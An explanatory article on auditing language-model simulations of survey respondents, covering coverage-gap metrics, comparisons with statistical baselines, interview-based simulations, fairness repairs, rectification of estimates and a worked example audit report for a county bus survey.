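We can't expect simulated people to match real ones exactly on a long survey, since 100 yes-or-no questions allow about 10<sup>30</sup> different sets of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, instead measure how close each real person is to the most similar simulated one. On each question, two people are 0 apart if they give the same answer and 1 apart if they choose opposite ends of a scale, or different options when the options have no order. Answers two steps apart on a five-point scale are 0.5 apart. The distance between two people is the average over all the questions both answered, so people who disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions are 0.30 apart.

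The respondent coverage gap takes four steps to calculate:

1. Find the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one.
2. Take the 95th percentile of those distances, the value that 95 percent of them don't exceed.
3. Do the same among the real respondents alone, using each person's nearest other real respondent.
4. Divide the first percentile by the second.

If *d*<sub>95</sub> is the 95th percentile, then

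respondent coverage gap = *d*<sub>95</sub>(real to simulated) / *d*<sub>95</sub>(real to real).

A value of 1 means the simulation covers real people about as well as a second sample of real people would. The division is necessary because nearest neighbors are farther apart when a sample is small or its members have unusual opinions. The simulated and real samples should also be the same size, since adding simulated people makes a close match more likely.

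The off-support ratio starts from the simulated people:

off-support ratio = *d*<sub>95</sub>(simulated to real) / *d*<sub>95</sub>(real to real).

Suppose the real-to-real figure is 0.20 and the real-to-simulated figure is 0.25, so the coverage gap is 1.25. If the simulated-to-real figure is 0.15, the off-support ratio is 0.75. The simulated people have contracted onto typical profiles, leaving unusual people without a counterpart. If the simulated-to-real figure is 0.25, the ratio is 1.25, and the simulation contains invented profiles that are not close to any real person. In Kumagae and Kaneko's two toy datasets illustrating this, the coverage gaps are almost the same, 2.06 and 2.17, but the off-support ratio is 0.55 for contraction and 2.24 for invented profiles.

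The coverage gap depends on whether each real person has a close simulated counterpart, not on how many counterparts they have. Simulation B in the opening example covers every real woman, so the coverage gap would miss any error in how common each combination is. The auditor would still need to check that separately.

### Six models against simple statistics

Kumagae and Kaneko used the US part of the World Values Survey, with 2,594 respondents, and the 2024 American National Election Studies, with 5,453. They picked 100 questions at random from each survey and formed groups, such as women in their thirties, defined by up to eight attributes, with 730 groups for the first survey and 603 for the second. Six language models each simulated 100 people per group. The models answered one question at a time and were given up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

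The researchers compared the models with three statistical methods that use the real answers from each group. Independent sampling draws each answer separately from the group's real answers to that question, as in simulation B. A Gaussian copula also reproduces the correlations between pairs of answers. A latent class model sorts the real people into two types and draws each simulated person's answers from one type.

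| Source of the answers | World Values Survey: coverage gap | World Values Survey: off-support ratio | Election Studies: coverage gap | Election Studies: off-support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
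| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Independent sampling | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |

A separate sample of real people scored 1.00 on both surveys. Every language model did worse than independent sampling, which isn't designed to produce coherent people. Gemini, Gemma and Llama produced profiles clustered around typical ones. On the election survey, the other three models produced profiles unlike any real person's.

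The statistical methods had an advantage because they used the answers of the people they had to match. When the researchers fitted these methods to different people from the same groups, the ranking mostly held, although Llama and independent sampling were almost tied on the election survey. Someone with enough real answers to fit a copula may not need a simulation, so the comparison is more useful for measuring how far the models fall short than for choosing which method to use.

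The researchers calibrated the simulated answers by changing some of them so that each group had the real marginal distribution on every question. The coverage gaps fell to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the World Values Survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the election survey. This was better than independent sampling but worse than the latent class model and the copula.

Stronger models, tested on a smaller set of groups, had mixed results. Replacing GPT-5.4-nano with GPT-5.4 reduced the coverage gap from 1.27 to 1.20 on the World Values Survey and from 1.39 to 1.26 on the election survey. Replacing Gemini Flash-Lite with Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the gap on the election survey but slightly increased it on the World Values Survey. Both larger models contracted more, with off-support ratios of 0.69 on the World Values Survey, so they may produce more believable people while leaving out more of the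 unusual ones.

Showing the models all of a simulated person's earlier answers reduced the gap in every case, to as little as 1.11, but never below the copula's gap. Changing the temperature made little difference. Simulating more people reduced the gap only slowly, and the three models tested still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.17 with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones. The study covers only US surveys and ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how well simulations with detailed life stories or extra training would do.

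### Why the usual measures missed the failure

Most evaluations compare marginal distributions, one question at a time. Kumagae and Kaneko calculated a standard distance between simulated and real distributions for the statistical methods and the calibrated models. On the World Values Survey, these distances were all between 0.08 and 0.11, although the coverage gaps ranged from 1.04 to 1.16.

An existing measure of correlation did no better. It calculates each group's average answer to every question, finds which averages rise and fall together across groups, and compares that pattern with the real one. Independent sampling scored 0.994 out of 1 on the World Values Survey, while two random halves of the real data scored 0.995 against each other. Independent sampling scores this well because the measure uses only group averages. Shuffling the answers to each question among a group's members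 would change neither the averages nor the score. This kind of shuffling can turn simulation A in the opening example into simulation B.

### The rarest 5 percent

The coverage gap can also miss small minorities. In a group of 100 real respondents, the five who are farthest from any simulated person could be moved farther away without changing the 95th percentile. If a minority makes up 3 percent of the people measured, a simulation could leave out all of them and still have a coverage gap of 1. Kumagae and Kaneko also used only groups with at least 100 real respondents, and 100 people is almost 4 percent of the World Values Survey sample and about 2 percent of the election sample.

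When the calculation used the maximum distance instead, every model still did worse than independent sampling. When it used the median, models beat independent sampling in five of the twelve combinations of model and survey. Gemini Flash-Lite's gap on the World Values Survey, for example, was 1.16, compared with 1.23 for independent sampling. A simulation whose profiles cluster around typical ones represents typical people well, so it scores well on a measure based on the median respondent.

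The maximum coverage gap depends on one person, who may have filled in the survey carelessly. An auditor can instead list the worst-covered 5 percent of people and check whether some groups make up a larger share of that list than of the whole sample. For a minority with enough respondents, the auditor should also calculate the coverage gap within that group.

### Good totals without any simulated people

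Companies often validate simulated panels by comparing their totals with a published survey. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) tested how much a match proves. The main analysis used three "check all that apply" questions, about Americans' media use, Americans' recent life events and Germans' concerns. Three to five models answered each question for up to 500 simulated people, each described by four demographic attributes.

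Simulated people never chose 66 of the 128 answer options, counting each option once for every model. In two of the five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, compared with 22 percent of real respondents. No simulated person in any of the five models had recently married, had a child or been a victim of crime. Some of the zeros for rarer events could be due to chance, but emergency-room visits are common enough that their absence points to a fault in the simulation. An auditor can run this check without real data by looking for plausible answers that no simulated person gives.

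Doudkin then asked the same models to estimate the percentage of the population that would choose each option, without simulating anyone. These estimates were off by an average of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the simulated panels, and were more accurate in all nine comparisons. The panels improved when each simulated person gave a probability for every option. With an adjustment for the German question, which allowed only two choices, their average error was 5.3 points. Simulating people can therefore help with totals, but matching a published total is no evidence that the individual respondents are realistic, because a model can also estimate totals well without simulating anyone.

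The published totals may also have been in the models' training data. To reduce that risk, Doudkin calculated unpublished figures for three narrow demographic groups. Using the national figures as the estimate for each group gave an average error of 7.0 points, compared with 7.5 for the direct estimates and 7.7 for the better version of the panels. Three groups is a small sample, but the panels Doudkin ran with two models on thirty more groups also did worse than the national figures.

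In another test, Doudkin shuffled the probabilities for each option among the simulated people. If the models had captured which answers tend to occur together in the same person, shuffling should have made the combinations less realistic. The effects were small on life events and inconsistent elsewhere, and on media use the shuffled version was slightly better for all three models. Doudkin works for a company with a commercial interest in simulated panels, though these results do little to support that interest.

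### Telling one person from another

Even if a set of simulated people covers the range of real people, an individual simulation may not accurately represent the particular person it stands in for. If an auditor swapped the names on two realistic simulated respondents, the coverage gap wouldn't change, but each would represent the wrong person.

Accuracy can hide this problem because many people give similar answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* compared simulations in four datasets with a baseline that predicts the average answer to each question for everyone. The baseline was more accurate than the simulations in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The paper also reviewed 52 studies that used simulated respondents. Only six compared the simulations with individual people across several questions, and none of the six used this baseline.

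The paper therefore looks at how each person's answer differs from the average. Some of that difference is noise, since people don't always give the same answer. In one dataset, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart, and 61 percent of the variation in these differences was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question. Someone may like jazz more than most people and cilantro less, so knowing that they tend to give high ratings doesn't help much to predict either rating. People's own earlier answers recovered 58 percent of this question-specific part, while the language model recovered about 10 percent.

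Extra training can make a simulation look better without improving how well it matches individuals. In one dataset, it raised the typical spread of the simulated answers from 63 to 93 percent of the real spread. But the model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific variation as before, so less of the variation in its answers matched the right person.

The same dataset comes from Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the resulting "digital twins" with the same people in 19 new studies. The twins were 74.8 percent accurate, compared with 74.6 percent for simulations given only demographic information and 62.9 percent for random answers. The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, better than the 0.15 for demographic simulations but still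 weak.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in Taiwan. Language models were given a person's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey and predicted that person's answers to 14 others. The best language model was right 52 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer was right 47 percent of the time, and a conventional model trained on other respondents was right 58 percent of the time. On whether Taiwan should move toward independence or unification, the language models averaged only 23 percent, against 56 percent for the conventional model. A high overall score could therefore hide poor accuracy on the question that matters most.

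### Simulations built from two-hour interviews

The strongest evidence for simulating individuals comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 US adults, each of whom talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then completed surveys, economic games and experiments, and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later. The researchers have since rerun the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often different predictions matched people's answers to the General Social Survey:

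| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations built from demographic descriptions were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer, but those built from interviews and surveys were substantially more accurate. Simulations built from both interviews and surveys also agreed with the real person more often (73 percent) than with a simulation that had no information about anyone (64 percent). Demographic simulations agreed with the real person less often (61 percent) than with the no-information simulation (75 percent).

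These results are much better than those for the digital twins, and the kind of information the simulations used probably matters. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring about four in ten more, even after the researchers removed questions that nearly repeated the interview. The digital twins were asked about more varied and unfamiliar topics. *Item-Mean Surrogates* also found that simulations recovered far more about individuals on policy questions than on other subjects. Newer models may also explain part of the difference.

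Adding information about people didn't make the simulations more accurate in economic games with real money. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with demographic descriptions and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Interviews may show what people believe about themselves but not how they act when generosity costs them money.

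Park and colleagues also measured the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups:

| Groups divided by | Demographic description | Interview and survey | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 points | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 points | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 points | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The retest column is a useful comparison because some groups answer less consistently than others, which makes them harder to predict. But equal gaps don't prove that the same groups score lowest in both columns. Not every gap shrank. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and using interviews without surveys widened the racial gap by 1.8 points. Differences by gender were close to zero.

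Much remains untested for minorities. Each gap above is for a single attribute, so the gaps don't show how well the simulations represent an intersectional subgroup such as older Black women. Only 53 participants identified as Asian, and people without a high school degree made up 2.3 percent of the sample, compared with a target of 10.6 percent. All the interviews were in English. The researchers call for more work on predicting how small subgroups respond to experiments.

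Better individual accuracy also didn't produce a fully realistic population. The spread of answers rose from 70 to 87 percent of the real spread. The average correlation between simulated people's attitudes and their ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, still above the 0.26 among real participants. People with unusual combinations of views may still be missing. Kumagae and Kaneko didn't test simulations built from interviews, so the coverage gap for those simulations is unknown.

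Park and two coauthors founded Simile, a company that sells this kind of simulation, though they collected the data before founding it. Academic researchers can apply for access to the survey answers and the simulations' responses, but the interviews aren't public. Keeping the interviews private protects participants but makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce.

### What a claim about an individual requires

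Anyone who claims that a model simulates a particular person needs to compare its answers with that person's real answers to questions the model hasn't seen. Matching the person's demographic group is not enough. The tests should cover the subjects the simulation will be used for, since success in simulating political attitudes didn't carry over to economic games.

The auditor also needs two comparisons, one with a prediction that ignores the person and one with the person's own consistency on a retest. These can be combined:

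share of the possible improvement = (simulation − common answer) / (retest − common answer).

Park and colleagues' best simulation was 72.8 percent accurate, compared with 59.3 percent for always choosing the most common answer and 79.5 percent for the retest. Its score is therefore (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about 67 percent, while the demographic simulation scores 5 percent. Dividing accuracy by retest accuracy alone would raise the best simulation's score to 92 percent, but always choosing the most common answer would score 75 percent on that scale. The auditor should repeat the calculation for each group.

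Retest consistency is a benchmark for a simulation's accuracy, but a simulation can exceed it. Suppose a person says yes 70 percent of the time and answers independently on each occasion. Their answers on two occasions will agree 58 percent of the time, but a simulation that always predicts yes will be right 70 percent of the time. Consistency also depends on the time between tests, because people may remember their answers after a day and may have changed their minds after a year.

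Simulating someone requires their consent, because the simulation could reveal their opinions or invent ones that others attribute to them. Park and colleagues told participants that the models would imitate how they might behave, that complete anonymity was hard to guarantee, and that future models might infer more about them than current ones can. Participants agreed to academic use only, and they have 25 years after the study to ask the researchers to remove their data. Members of a small minority may need extra protection, because a few details about their lives can identify them even without a name.

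## Repairing and reporting what an audit finds

An audit can show that a system treats a group badly without showing why, and the right repair depends on the cause. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) builds on a framework that separates three causes. For example, a hiring model that learns from employees' past performance reviews may rank women below men for any of these reasons. Women may have had fewer chances to gain experience, which the framework calls life's bias. Managers may have underrated women's work, which is measurement bias. Or the model may introduce a difference that isn't in the reviews, which is technical bias.

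Better engineering can remove technical bias. Correcting measurement bias requires more accurate reviews, and addressing life's bias requires deciding how far the employer should make up for unfairness elsewhere.

### More data and worst-group training

If a model does badly on a group because it was trained on too few of its members, the best repair is to collect more data on them, since this doesn't require making the model worse for anyone else. However, the organization has to find those people and ask them for personal information. More data won't help if it repeats the same bias. If a model is trained on performance reviews by managers who underrated women, it would still learn to underrate women after another 10,000 reviews by the same managers.

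A developer can also change the goal of training. Ordinary training looks for the model settings, *θ*, that make the average loss as small as possible, where loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. If *L*<sub>g</sub>(*θ*) is the average loss in group *g* and *w*<sub>g</sub> is the group's share of the data, the two goals are:

ordinary training: minimize Σ *w*<sub>g</sub> × *L*<sub>g</sub>(*θ*)

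worst-group training: minimize max<sub>g</sub> *L*<sub>g</sub>(*θ*)

The training program repeatedly measures each group's loss, gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, regardless of that group's size, and adjusts the model.

Worst-group training can increase errors for everyone else. In the earlier dilution example, the old model made errors on 5 percent of 9,500 majority members and 30 percent of 500 minority members. Suppose worst-group training changes those rates to 8 percent for the majority and 20 percent for the minority. The minority has 50 fewer errors, but the majority has 285 more, and the overall error rate rises from 6.25 to 8.6 percent.

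Worst-group training can also fail. A large model can memorize its training examples until its loss is near zero for every group. This leaves the training almost nothing to correct, even if the model still makes many mistakes about new people. Developers need to limit memorization, for example by stopping training early, and check the result on people the model hasn't seen. If one group's outcomes are hard for any model to predict, worst-group training may reduce accuracy for other groups without helping that one.

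### Different cutoffs for different groups

An organization can instead leave the model alone and change the score that people need to qualify. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of the majority applicants who would repay a loan, but only 60 percent of the minority applicants who would. Lowering the cutoff for minority applicants raises their 60 percent to 80 percent. It also raises the approval rate from 10 to 25 percent among minority applicants who would default. If 700 of 1,000 minority applicants would repay, 140 more of them get loans, and so do 45 more applicants who will default.

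Weerts and colleagues count a loan that a borrower can't repay as a harm to that borrower, so this repair helps some members of the minority and hurts others. The algorithm they examine can also randomize its cutoffs, so two people from the same group with the same score may get different decisions.

Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited US employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The same statute can make an employer liable for a test's disparate impact and forbid the simplest way to remove it. A safer course is to find a different test or model that predicts performance about as well with a smaller gap between groups, then apply one cutoff to everyone. Similarly, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race or sex.

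### Leveling down

Suppose a hospital's software finds a disease in 90 percent of the majority patients who have it and 70 percent of the minority patients who have it. The hospital could make the two rates equal by lowering the majority's rate to 70 percent. If 950 majority patients and 50 minority patients have the disease, the software would then miss 190 more cases in the majority and find no more in the minority. If both rates were 78 percent instead, it would find 4 more cases in the minority than it does now and miss 114 more in the majority.

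Critics object that fairness algorithms often reach parity by making some people worse off and nobody better, which they call leveling down. This can happen because an algorithm designed to close the gap between two rates can do so either by raising the lower rate or by lowering the higher one.

One reply is that people can want parity without thinking equality is good in itself. They may object to how the gap arose, for instance because the developer tested the software only on the majority. Missing more majority cases wouldn't fix that, so they have no reason to welcome it. This is a good defense of using parity to detect unfairness, but a weaker defense of making it an algorithm's target. The objection to parity also has less force when the benefit is scarce. If an employer has only 60 interviews to offer, an interview denied to one applicant can go to another.

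The critics propose a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead. If the hospital had to find at least 80 percent of cases in each group, it would need to find five more in the minority and could keep finding 90 percent in the majority. A 10-point gap would remain, and someone would have to justify the minimum. The repair may also produce more false alarms in the minority, which matters if the treatment has severe side effects. Whichever rule an organization adopts, the auditor should publish the change in the gap and how many people in each group gain and lose from the repair.

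### Repairing a closed language model

Many organizations use a language model that they can't retrain, so they can change only what they do with its output. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, tested a way to do this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and three open models, all now outdated. In one task, the aim was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 without being told the person's race. The researchers took three steps:

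1. They prompted the model for the probability that the person has a high income and the probability that the person belongs to each of five racial groups.
2. They adjusted these probabilities using examples in which they knew both the income and the race.
3. They trained a small separate classifier on the adjusted probabilities, with a fairness requirement built in.

On five datasets, this repair generally gave better combinations of accuracy and parity than leaving the predictions unrepaired. In a test with Llama models and fewer than 1,000 training examples, it also did better than fair classifiers trained directly on the original data, but direct training did better when there were more examples.

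The method doesn't require recording an applicant's race when a decision is made, but it still uses a guess about race, so it may not avoid the legal problem with separate cutoffs. The guess can also be poor. On a dataset about criminal defendants, race predicted from the model's output was correct about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some online comments mentioned several religions, and because some combinations were rare, Xian and colleagues weighted each combination by its size. A repair could do well on that measure and still leave the rarest combinations as badly off as before.

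Unclear documentation also makes it difficult to choose a repair for intersectional subgroups. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of 20 repair methods. For 13 of them, they found no clear statement of whether the method could handle anything beyond an attribute with two values, such as male or female. They propose a standard information sheet for each method, covering what it changes, which definition of fairness it uses, its technical limits and where people have tested it. An auditor who recommends a repair could attach its sheet to the report.

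### Rectifying a simulated survey

For a simulated survey, a researcher can correct the estimate without changing the simulated people. This is called rectification. The researcher surveys a small random sample of real people, simulates each of them, and adds the average difference to the result from a much larger simulated sample:

corrected average = simulated average + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

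Suppose 62 percent of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. In a sample of 100 real people, 55 support it, but 63 of their simulated counterparts do. Subtracting this 8-point gap from 62 percent gives a corrected estimate of 54 percent.

This is right on average, but a poor simulation can make the estimate less precise than the 100 real answers alone. Researchers can therefore multiply every simulated answer by a number *λ* between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the estimated uncertainty:

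corrected average = *λ* × simulated average + average of (real answer − *λ* × simulated answer)

If *λ* is 0, the estimate is simply the average of the real people.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested both versions on Americans' daily calorie intake and on two opinion questions, using 100 real people each time. The models were three small open ones and GPT-4o mini. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true figure:

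| Basis of the simulation | No correction | Full difference (*λ* = 1) | Tuned *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained further on earlier answers to the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| Model trained further on other survey data | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| Demographic description | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| Description and summary of the person's past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |

The paper's summary gives the range without correction as 24 to 86 percent, but the 24 percent figure comes from a baseline that used no language model.

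Most of the precision in the tuned results came from the 100 real people. The average *λ* was 0.15 for calories and 0.3 and 0.05 for the opinion questions, so the simulated answers had little influence. They added as much precision as 1 to 14 more real respondents would have. With the full difference, the simulation made the estimates less precise, equivalent to a survey of only 27 to 86 people.

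The gain is small because it depends on how well the simulation captures differences between individuals. If *r* is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers, and the simulated sample is very large, the best *λ* makes *n* real people as informative as *n* / (1 − *r*²) would be without the simulation. For the digital twins described earlier, *r* averaged 0.20, so 100 real people would be as informative as about 104. A correlation of 0.5 would raise that to 133.

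Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 real answers between training the model and correcting its estimates. The error was lowest when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction.

### A pooled correction repeats the original fault

A correction averaged over everyone can miss errors about a minority, just as an average bias measure can. In the earlier cancellation example, the simulation understated support by 2 points in the majority, which is 90 percent of the population, and overstated it by 18 points in the minority. The pooled correction is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−18) = 0, so rectification changes nothing, and the 18-point error in the minority remains however many people the researcher surveys.

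Pooling groups to calculate a correction can create an error. If a simulation is exactly right about a 10% minority but overstates the majority's support by 10 points, the pooled correction is −9 points. Applying it to everyone makes the minority's figure 9 points too low.

Something like this happened when Krsteski and colleagues applied a pooled correction to seven groups in the calorie data. The error fell in six groups, including from 13.9 to 8.7 percent for men, but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. The smallest group had 717 people and each group was defined by one attribute, so the test provides little evidence about small or intersectional subgroups. The researchers warn that rectification can pull estimates toward the majority's pattern.

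The remedy is a separate correction for each group, which requires answers from real people in each group. A random sample of 100 would include about ten members of the minority in the example, giving a margin of error of about 30 points. A margin of 5 points would require about 369 members. If simulated and real answers correlated at 0.20, using the simulation would reduce that number to about 354. With that many real answers, the researcher could report them without the simulation.

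*Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a training method that learns how answers shift between subgroups and needs 53 to 69 percent less real data. That could lower the cost of collecting data, but checking the result for a minority would still require real members of that minority.

### Restoring variety

Rectification leaves the simulated people as uniform or stereotyped as before, which matters if a company wants to ask them follow-up questions. In November 2026, Bang and colleagues proposed latent-predisposition personas, which try to fix this by giving each simulated person lasting differences from others in their party.

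The researchers randomly assign each simulated person a level of political engagement, priorities among six values, and a position on each issue relative to people with similar politics, such as "somewhat more conservative" on climate. The most engaged people have no stated disagreements with their party, while the least engaged depart from its usual position on about four issues in five. The language model then gives a probability for each answer, and the researchers raise the probabilities of the most likely answers so that a person asked twice usually answers the same way. Finally, they adjust the answers to match real survey results for each party.

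The main test compared methods whose simulated people were about equally consistent, measuring how far the correlations between simulated answers were from the real ones. With Qwen3.8-27B on the survey about climate, taxes and other issues, the method's error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. It closed almost half of the gap between the best alternative and the real samples. The method had the lowest error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys.

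It was less successful with GPT-6.1-Sol, where telling the model that real people hold mixed views gave a lower error, 1.91 compared with 2.22. The model applied each stated disagreement to every question on a topic, which made those answers too similar. Simulated people still overreacted to news stories. On average, a story moved real people's opinions on its topic by 0.10 standard deviations, but moved the Qwen personas' opinions by 0.39 to 0.48.

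The method has a more basic limitation for minorities. The random disagreements vary in both directions around the party's usual position. They can add variety among Black Republicans, for example, but they don't capture how Black Republicans as a group differ from other Republicans. The final adjustment uses results by party, so it wouldn't correct that error either.

### Matching the evidence to the use

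Whether a simulation is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with it. The framework of Kutzner and colleagues, from September 2026, therefore requires a report to state which kinds of evidence it offers, separately for each subgroup:

| Evidence | What the auditor compares with real people | Example for an electric-car tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Location (L0) | Averages and shares | Share of households already charging at the desired hours |
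| Dispersion (L1) | Spread of answers | Spread of charging times |
| Response process (L2) | Consistency and reactions to wording or order | Whether reordering the questions changes the answers |
| Structure (L3) | Relationships between answers | How charging times vary with household type |
| Experimental (E) | Effect of a change | How far the tariff shifts charging |
| Behavioral (C) | What people actually do | Charging times from electricity meters |

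Simulated people can be too consistent. When researchers ask real people how satisfied they are with life in general and with one part of it, the two answers correlate at about 0.32 or 0.67, depending on which question comes first. A simulation that didn't reproduce this shift would be useless for testing the effects of question order.

Kutzner and colleagues set different requirements for three uses:

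| Use | Evidence required for each relevant subgroup |
|---|---|
| Exploring ideas or testing a questionnaire | L0 to L2, and disclosure of any subgroup without real data |
| Replacing real people in a comparison of groups or conditions | L0 to L3 and E, plus real data for calibration or rectification |
| Predicting behavior, or dividing resources between groups | C, with results at least as good as simple baselines such as demographic averages |

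The last requirement rules out a lot. What people say and what they do often differ, especially when acting requires some sacrifice, and Kutzner and colleagues know of no behavioral tests of simulated people outside laboratory tasks and economic games. By their standard, a company shouldn't yet rely on simulated customers to forecast sales. A pollster who only wants to know people's opinions can check the simulation against survey answers. The requirement for exploration may be too strict, since someone who just wants ideas for survey questions could test those questions on real people later.

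Their checklist has twelve items. A report should state what the simulation is for, which evidence it claims, which real people it used for comparison, and which groups the researchers chose in advance. It should describe how they built the simulated people and which model and settings they used. It should give the results for every group, including the worst-group figure, the spread of answers, and whether answers relate to one another as they do among real people. It should also present behavioral evidence or say there is none, show how much answers vary when nothing has changed, and disclose who ran and paid for the validation. At a minimum, it should give the intended use, the evidence claimed, and the results by group.

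Four of the framework's seven authors are founders or employees of Artificial Societies, which sells simulated audiences, and the company paid for the other three authors' time. The framework is a proposal, and nobody has shown that following it leads to better decisions. Still, it's a fairly strict standard for a company in this business to support.

### When to report "cannot tell" or "do not use"

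An auditor should decide in advance how large an error is acceptable, then compare that tolerance with the range of errors consistent with the data. If the tolerance is 6 points and the range for a group is −3 to +5, the simulation is accurate enough for that group. If the range is +17 to +27, the result is "do not use." If it is −9 to +27, the simulation might be accurate or badly wrong, and the result is "cannot tell."

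Kutzner and colleagues note that 30 real respondents are too few to support a strong claim in either direction. An audit result of "cannot tell" shouldn't count as a pass. If a mistake could deprive people of a service, the organization should wait for more data or consult the group directly. A result of "do not use" can apply to one group or one purpose rather than the whole system. It is also the right result for decision-making software if no lawful repair brings a group up to the minimum acceptable rate.

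### A model report

All the figures in this example are invented.

**Simulated survey on evening buses, Example County**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do adults support replacing evening bus routes with vans they book by phone? |
| Intended use | Drafting survey questions and leaflets, not choosing routes or forecasting ridership |
| Evidence claimed | Location, dispersion and response process; none on behavior |
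| Real people | 2,200 adults, surveyed in October 2026, with extra interviews in small groups |
| Simulation | 20,000 simulated people per group; model version, dates, prompt and settings attached |
| Set in advance | The groups; an error of at most 6 points; a spread 0.8 to 1.25 times the real one |
| Who checked | The county auditor, who has no financial ties to the vendor |

| Group (share of adults) | Real people | Real support | Simulated support | Error in points (95% range) | Simulated spread ÷ real spread | Result |
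|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, under 65 (60%) | 800 | 63% | 61% | −2 (−5 to +1) | 0.88 | Use |
| Urban, 65 and over (15%) | 500 | 58% | 59% | +1 (−3 to +5) | 0.85 | Use |
| Rural, under 65 (20%) | 500 | 57% | 58% | +1 (−3 to +5) | 0.83 | Use |
| Rural, 65 and over (5%) | 400 | 36% | 58% | +22 (+17 to +27) | 0.46 | Do not use |
| Blind or low vision, any age or area (2%) | 30 | 50% | 59% | +9 (−9 to +27) | Too few people | Cannot tell |
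| Everyone | 2,200 | 60% | 60% | 0 (−2 to +3) | 0.84 | See groups |

In each of the four age and area groups, 8 to 10 percent of real people changed sides when asked again two weeks later, compared with 7 to 9 percent of simulated people. There were too few blind and low-vision respondents to compare.

**Worst-group figure.** The simulation overstates support among older rural adults by 22 points. This result holds after correction for testing five groups.

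To repair this error, the county will use the real figure of 36 percent for older rural adults, with a margin of 5 points. A pooled correction would be close to zero and would leave the error in place.

The county will interview about 350 more adults who are blind or have low vision before using the simulation for them. It will repeat the whole check if the vendor changes the model.
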